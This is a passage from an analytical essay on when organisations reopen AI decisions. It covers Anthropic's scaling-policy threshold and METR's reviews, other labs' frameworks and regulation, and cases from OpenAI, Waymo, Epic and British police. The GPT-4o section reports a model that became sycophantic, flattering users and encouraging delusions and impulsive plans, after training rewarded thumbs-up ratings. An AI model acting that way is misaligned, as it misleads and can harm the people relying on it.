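Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so the yearly multiplier is squared. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for ninefold progress overall. Twice that rate would be 81-fold progress (9 × 9). At 1.9 times the rate, progress would be about 65-fold, which is just short of the threshold even though the situation is nearly the same.

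In the public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report, where its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

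METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The August report had understated the acceleration, mostly by reporting an uncertain estimate as a plain "not yet".

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises a larger study that METR published the same day. Over eleven weeks, staff equal to about two and a half full-time people examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models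 gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

Readers can't check much of the evidence behind these judgements. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this material could help other developers move faster. METR could at least disclose that its findings depended on redacted material. It had a weaker position in its earlier review of the misalignment rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

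Anthropic's position then changed within days. In a filing for its planned share sale, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold (quoted in Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, in an amended filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy's wording, "observe or expect", allows for that.

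Meeting the threshold has modest consequences under version 3.4. Anthropic must now get an external review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers such a model, and its conditional promises about competitors can apply. It also plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and better tests of its safeguards, although much of this was already a goal. It doesn't have to pause or reach any higher security standard first.

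Version 2.2 was stricter about what Williams and Freund regard as essentially the same threshold. It required at least enough security to stop a state from stealing the model. It also required Anthropic to treat a threshold as crossed unless it could show otherwise, and Anthropic could hardly have shown that in August with an internal estimate just under two. The old footnote about competitors might still have let Anthropic avoid these requirements, but Anthropic would have had to invoke it openly.

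### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also tie safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts new testing or analysis? | Three to six months passing, or a significantly more capable model | A new frontier model, an unexpected jump in ability, or new conditions of use that make the old reports inapplicable | A new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new abilities or much better performance |
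| Who accepts the risk? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and the Trust | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body that the framework does not identify |
| Does use inside the company count? | Yes, if the model could pose significantly greater risks than those already analysed | Partly: major internal agents need testing, and models at the highest risk level need safeguards during development | Partly: large-scale internal use needs a safety case once a model reaches certain levels of ability in AI research |

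OpenAI's trigger for new conditions of use is the closest to what the hospital needs. If OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model that they could previously only query, the old safety argument may no longer hold, even though the model is the same. Anthropic's calendar rule has the advantage of requiring a review even when nobody thinks anything important has changed.

OpenAI is also the most explicit about acceptance, because its framework makes the company's leadership responsible for accepting any residual risk. But it too reserves the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy was therefore not a break with an industry of firm limits.

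Internal use matters because a developer may use its strongest model inside the company for months before releasing it, or may never release it. A rule that takes effect at public release would never have applied to Model 2.

### What the EU Code and California's SB 53 require

The EU AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", such as large-scale help with weapons or cyberattacks, or humans losing control of AI. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

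Signatories must set acceptance criteria for each systemic risk. The criteria must include measurable tiers, defined at least partly by what the model can do, including one the model has not yet reached. Signatories must explain why the risk at each tier would be acceptable and leave a safety margin for errors in their tests. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must restrict or withdraw the model, or add safeguards and assess it again.

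The Code therefore still requires a model to meet an absolute risk limit before its developer can proceed, a requirement that Anthropic removed from its own policy. Each developer sets its own limit, but may not be able to meet it by arguing that competitors are worse.

The Code also has the best-designed trigger of any of these documents. A developer must update its Model Report, the safety file it gives to the EU's AI Office, when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. Further training, new tools, a different pattern of use or a serious incident could all be grounds. The developer must finish the update before releasing any deliberate change. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed. Because the trigger depends on the reasons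 for accepting the risk, not the size of a model update, it would cover a filter that had been off for eleven months.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year, but doesn't set a level of acceptable risk. If developers materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

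SB 53 adds a legal penalty for ignoring a published framework, but developers can still write a weaker one. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, so rewriting the RSP doesn't necessarily change what a regulator can enforce.

### Can a developer be bound by a limit it can rewrite?

A critic could fairly say that a developer that sets, applies and rewrites its own limit has never accepted a fixed amount of risk. The research threshold is the best evidence. Anthropic dropped the lower level when it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had reached it, then clarified the remaining level twice, each time excluding an interpretation under which a model might have crossed it sooner. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who propose those changes, also accept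 the risk.

Anthropic replies that it wrote the early limits before anyone understood the risks. In 2023 its models were essentially chat programs. The first policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, and Anthropic later decided that the level it had chosen did not justify ASL-3 safeguards. Keeping that threshold would have directed effort at the wrong problem. It also turned out that a model could pass the biology tests without being able to make a weapon. A company that could never correct such mistakes would have good reason to set only vague limits.

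This reply justifies changing a test that measures the wrong thing, but not the larger change in version 3, which removed what has to happen when a model fails the test. Anthropic justifies that change with the collective action argument, which is about competitors and would apply just as well if everyone had understood the risks perfectly from the start. The critic should also concede that the old limit was never very fixed. Nobody had defined "acceptable", the safeguards for the highest levels were mostly unwritten, and the footnote about competitors was there all along.

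The best protection would be to separate the decision to change a threshold from the decision about whether a model has crossed it. The FDA does this by requiring manufacturers to get approval before altering their change control plans, so a company can't fail its own protocol and then rewrite it. No outside body has that power over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). An easier safeguard would be for developers to report results against both the old and new thresholds for a while after each revision. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, but these show only how the wording changed, not whether a model would have passed under the old version. If Anthropic had also judged its July models by version 2.2, readers could have learned in August instead of November that it couldn't rule out having crossed the threshold.

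## What has led organisations to reopen a decision, and what has stopped them?

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every few months even if nothing has gone wrong. Most organisations that use or sell AI have no such deadline, and in the best-known cases they reopened a decision after failures that outsiders could see.

### OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI approved an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans.

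OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about the approval. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change rewarded the model in training for the kind of answer users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

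Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Managers weighed the good results against the testers' vague warning and released the update, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

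The user trial was poorly suited to revealing this fault. It relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to get, and a model that flatters people will do well on any test of whether they like its answers.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from its monitoring, which included user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

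OpenAI therefore reopened the decision quickly, but it could have avoided the episode by acting on what its own testers had told it. It has since promised to block releases over problems of this kind even when the evidence is qualitative and the numbers look good. It also promised to announce subtle updates; it hadn't announced this one because it expected few people to notice.

### California bars Waymo from freeways

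The driverless taxi company Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of driving on freeways without passengers. The new service put the cars near roadworks at high speed.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the incidents the day after the last five occurred, and restricted freeway driving until the company had better ways of handling closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between traffic cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the committee imposed restrictions again the next day. Waymo gave these dates in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo blamed software that sometimes failed to recognise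 a construction zone, or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June to issue a recall, and by 29 June every driverless car had new software. The company started returning to freeways on 25 June, although Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, dates the gradual return of passenger rides to late July.

The repair didn't solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Another car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The bar will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the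 problem (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*).

Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. It told Paoletto (2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) that it wanted to evaluate its performance. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had already fixed a fault in how its cars respond to police directing traffic at junctions. It was still working on the other fault, in how they handle closed freeway lanes, so for now the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

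Waymo's overall crash record is good. The company found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing serious injury. A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

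The record is compatible with the bar because Waymo's figures stop in June, before the autumn incidents, and most of the miles were probably on city streets. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so old miles may be weak evidence about the current system. An average can also hide a serious problem in one setting, as the hospital's overall miss rate can hide a problem with letters about children.

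California had good reason not to wait for a collision in the closed lanes. Waymo emphasises that nobody was hurt there, but with no collisions in 11 incidents, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision is still about 24% per incident.

### Did Waymo's school-bus repair work?

An earlier recall shows how hard it can be to tell whether a repair has worked. American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other vehicles would do. With both in place, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus might treat itself as an obstruction and drive on. As with GPT-4o, the fault came from changes that each looked harmless on their own.

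Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, soon after the release reached most cars. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report of one incident, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo's committee ordered a repair on 30 October, and every affected car had it by 17 November. The Safety Board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses but still decided on 2 December to recall the software.

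The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the repair was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) notes that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the repair.

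The fault had existed for only about two months before the repair, and almost a year had passed since. If the rate of incidents had stayed the same, over 80% would have come after the repair. The fact that most did could therefore mean no improvement or a substantial one. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. To determine whether the repair reduced the rate, NHTSA would need the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus in each period.

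### Epic's sepsis model

The standard example from medicine is an older case, a model that warned hospital staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, sold the model, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for telling patients with sepsis from the rest, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

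Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. The model's AUC was only 0.63. It raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model to their hospital, as customers were supposed to do before using it.

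The model's performance at that hospital may never have matched the supplier's figures, so the problem wasn't necessarily drift. The model did drift later, during the COVID-19 pandemic. A second Michigan-led study, of 24 hospitals, found that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan's own hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020 because nurses were getting too many.

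In October 2022, about 15 months after the outside test appeared, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model. Epic now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. It also changed the definition of when sepsis begins and made the model rely less on orders for antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a warning based on that order may come too late to help.

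### A police decision that lasted a month

British police can use facial recognition software to compare a suspect's photograph with millions of custody pictures in the Police National Database. The government commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software. In September 2024, police leaders learned that it was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women and Black people. At one setting, it gave a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people who weren't in the database, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The software hadn't changed, but these findings undermined its earlier approval.

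The National Police Chiefs' Council told forces to require a closer resemblance before accepting a possible match. This greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that produced any possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month. The public found out only in December 2025, when *The Guardian* and Liberty Investigates, a British investigative newsroom, published the documents. By then the Home Office had bought a replacement, which it planned to test in early 2026.

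The forces' concern was reasonable, because some of the lost matches would have been correct and officers are supposed to check every match by eye. But the forces gained the leads while other people bore the risk of a false match. If the council wanted to accept that risk, it should have said so publicly, given a reason and set a review date.

### Who raised the alarm?

| Case | Who raised the alarm | How long the response took |
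|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | A few testers before release; users and OpenAI's monitoring afterwards | About four days from the start of the release |
| Waymo, school buses | Waymo's monitoring, then the press and schools | About six weeks from wide release to ordering a repair |
| Waymo, freeways in May | Waymo's own committee acted first | One day |
| Waymo, freeways in November | The state regulator acted first | About six weeks from the start of October |
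| Epic | University researchers | About 15 months from publication to the reported revision |
| Police face search | A laboratory working for the government | Action at once, which police reversed a month later |

Insiders often had the first sign of trouble, but outsiders did more to make the response public or force it to go further. For example, Waymo found the first school-bus incident itself, but the regulator asked a year later whether the repair had worked.

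These cases are a biased sample. A company that finds and repairs a fault in testing has little reason to tell anyone, so published cases probably understate how often internal monitoring works. They also omit faults that nobody has noticed. Waymo is unusually well documented because its cars drive in public and federal law requires it to report safety defects, even when it owns every affected car and has already repaired them. A hospital that switches off a letter-sorting model may leave no public record.

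### Surveys, recalls and incident reports

Surveys avoid some of this bias, though they depend on what organisations say about themselves. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Health Affairs*, used a 2023 survey with answers from 2,425 American hospitals. About 65% used AI or other predictive models. Of those, 61% said they had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% said they had checked the models for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to have made these checks.

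In a federal analysis of the following year's survey, 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI reported evaluating its accuracy, and 79% reported some evaluation or monitoring after adoption. The two analyses may have counted evaluations differently, so the rise from 61% to 82% could exaggerate the improvement. A hospital could also answer "yes" after checking 20 letters once. Neither survey shows how many hospitals had decided what result would make them stop using the AI.

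For software developers, the closest evidence is the earlier study of retired language models, which found few recorded evaluations but covered only open-source projects.

A problem that is serious enough can lead to a recall. Branden Lee and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA Health Forum*, examined 950 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. They found 182 recalls, affecting 60 devices, or about 6%. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices with no reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. The early recalls suggest that many faults were there from the start, so a first review after a few months would be more useful than one after several years.

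The 6% figure doesn't measure how many devices have faults, because a recall requires somebody to notice the fault. A company that monitors carefully may have more recalls than one that doesn't.

Incident reports are harder still to interpret. Jessica Handley and colleagues (2024), in *npj Digital Medicine*, read 429 reports to the FDA about devices that use AI. They judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI itself and that another 148 contained too little information to tell. In the same journal, Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) found that a handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports about AI devices. Those products may be unusually faulty, but it is at least as likely that their users are better at reporting problems.

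### What practitioners say gets in the way

Rao and colleagues collected practitioners' explanations in a report for NIST, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The report draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025. Experts from more than ten federal agencies took part, along with about 200 from companies and universities. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by subject and did the same with extracts from 87 papers.

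Many of the obstacles arise before monitoring starts. Participants asked whether anyone had established a baseline, and said organisations needed thresholds to trigger a review or repair. Without these, the hospital could know that its model missed four letters last week but not whether that was unusual.

Late and expensive labels are another obstacle, and human reviewers can't keep up when a system spreads quickly to new users and sites. One participant complained that an organisation could take months to approve a simple study of how people were using its system, by which time the supplier may have changed the model.

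Incentives to monitor systems and report incidents are also weak. One participant said suppliers had little reason to build monitoring unless customers would pay extra, and others pointed out that reporting an incident could harm whoever reported it. Some organisations lack staff who know what to measure, which the participants thought could lead to blind spots and overconfidence.

The most important complaint for reopening decisions was that it is unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". An organisation can pay for good monitoring and still fail to act on the results. The hospital's table of events and responses is meant to prevent this by naming in advance who may suspend the model.

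The workshops paid relatively more attention than the papers to how people interact with AI systems, and less to security. Researchers may therefore have neglected these interactions. The GPT-4o update failed in this area, since the harm came from how the model's answers affected the people reading them.

Rao and colleagues recorded what participants said but did not measure how common each obstacle was. The participants chose to attend a workshop on monitoring, so they probably took it more seriously than most organisations do. The report is better evidence that these obstacles exist than of which matters most.

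### Why people who know about a problem don't act

Missing data can't explain every delay. OpenAI's managers had heard the testers' doubts, and police leaders had the laboratory's figures. Research on organisations offers four further explanations, but only two have much direct support from AI systems:

| Cause | Where the evidence comes from | Evidence from AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation of commitment | Investment experiments, software projects | Little direct evidence |
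| Normalisation of deviance | The *Challenger* space shuttle disaster | Little direct evidence |
| Alarm fatigue | Hospital alarms and drug warnings | Good for alerts that AI tools send to staff, weak for alarms about the tools themselves |
| Unclear ownership | Disputes between suppliers and customers | Individual cases and practitioners' accounts |

**Escalation of commitment** means putting more into a failing choice because one has already invested in it. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to divide a company's research money between two divisions. Students who had earlier chosen a division and then learned that it had done badly gave it an average of about $13 million of the next $20 million, compared with about $9 million from students who had inherited the same bad choice from somebody else.

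The closest evidence to AI comes from ordinary software. Mark Keil and colleagues (2000) surveyed auditors of computer systems and estimated that 30% to 40% of software projects showed some escalation. AI projects probably do too, and if so, the person who approved the hospital's model is a poor choice to decide alone whether it has failed. But a newcomer may not understand why the hospital accepted the risk. A sensible compromise would be for the original approver to present the evidence and share the decision with someone else.

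**Normalisation of deviance** is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how a group comes to accept warning signs because nothing terrible has followed them. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how engineers and managers kept finding damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time the shuttle came back safely, they accepted a little more damage. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died.

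In April and May, Waymo's committee restricted freeway driving within a day of a cluster of incidents, but in November the cars were still on freeways after eight incidents in five weeks. The incidents may have seemed less alarming once several had ended harmlessly. But the autumn incidents were also more spread out, and Waymo may already have been working on a repair. Only the committee's records could show which explanation is right.

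The night before *Challenger* launched, engineers feared that cold weather would stiffen its booster seals, but they couldn't put a number on the danger and managers overruled them. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position with GPT-4o, though with far less at stake. In both cases, the people who wanted to wait had to prove that there was a problem when others could point to reassuring data. An organisation can change this by letting a named expert delay a release for a few days without numerical proof, which gives someone time to design a test for the suspected problem.

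**Alarm fatigue** sets in when people receive so many warnings that they stop responding. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of computerised drug safety alerts. AI tools can cause the same problem. About seven in eight of the patients Epic's model flagged at Michigan didn't have sepsis.

An alarm about the model itself might go to one manager a few times a year, so the research on nurses and doctors may not apply. The risk will grow if an organisation runs hundreds of models with several charts each. If 200 charts each gave one false alarm a year, somebody would have to investigate almost one every working day.

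**Unclear ownership** is the obstacle best supported by evidence from AI systems. Epic thought hospitals should tune its model, but many hospitals had presumably bought it believing that it worked. Rao and colleagues write that developers often don't know how customers use their models unless told, and that customers can't see inside the products they buy. Developers and customers can therefore each reasonably assume that the other is checking.

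Waymo avoids this problem because it writes the software, owns the cars and runs the service. Once it had decided on its school-bus repair, it installed the repair in more than 3,000 cars in less than three weeks. The repair may not have been good enough, but it was clear who was responsible for making it. A hospital and its supplier are separate organisations, but they can agree in their contract who measures the miss rate, who must be told if it rises, and how soon.

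### When stopping is the mistake

Organisations can also be too quick to withdraw a system, or too slow to adopt one that is safer than what they have. These mistakes attract less attention than harm from a model in use, because a patient whom an unused model would have helped will probably never know to complain.

People seem to judge machines more harshly than they judge other people. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) asked volunteers to bet on forecasts made by either a statistical model or a person. Volunteers who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. A hospital committee that has just read about one cancer missed by an AI system could easily react the same way, without asking how many cancers the hospital's staff would have missed.

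Waiting for better evidence can also do harm. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2025) found that screening with AI support detected 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual procedure, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. A programme that screens 500,000 women a year would find about 700 fewer cancers for each year it delayed adopting AI support. Some of those cancers would never have caused harm, so 700 overstates the loss, but some loss is likely.

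A hospital that gave up on all sepsis models after reading about the failure of Epic's might have lost a useful one. Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) studied a different sepsis warning system at five American hospitals. Among patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjusting for differences between patients. The study wasn't randomised, so the faster response may not explain the whole difference.

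Nidhi Kalra and David Groves (2017) of the research organisation RAND compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In most of the futures they modelled, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives, partly because the cars improved faster with use. Reimer, by contrast, told Sataua that robotaxis need to be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are to expand. He may be right about what the public will tolerate, but waiting for cars to meet that standard would mean more deaths if they were already safer than the drivers they replaced.

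This argument doesn't show that California was wrong. The ban covers only freeways, and Waymo's cars still give more than half a million rides a week on other roads. It is also unclear whether the cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, where they have carried the public for only about a year. If they are safer, some passengers are now at greater risk because they have switched to human drivers, but if not, the ban protects both passengers and road workers.

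The bar makes the question harder to answer, because Waymo can't collect driverless miles on California's freeways while it lasts. The company is still testing there with specialists behind the wheel, which should show whether the new software recognises a closed lane. A regulator can reduce this problem by stating in advance what evidence would end the bar, such as how many encounters with roadworks it requires and how many errors it would accept. With no errors in 300 encounters, for example, Waymo could say with 95% confidence that its cars enter a closed lane in fewer than 1% of encounters. Since its cars may pass roadworks thousands of times a month, California might reasonably want a much lower rate.
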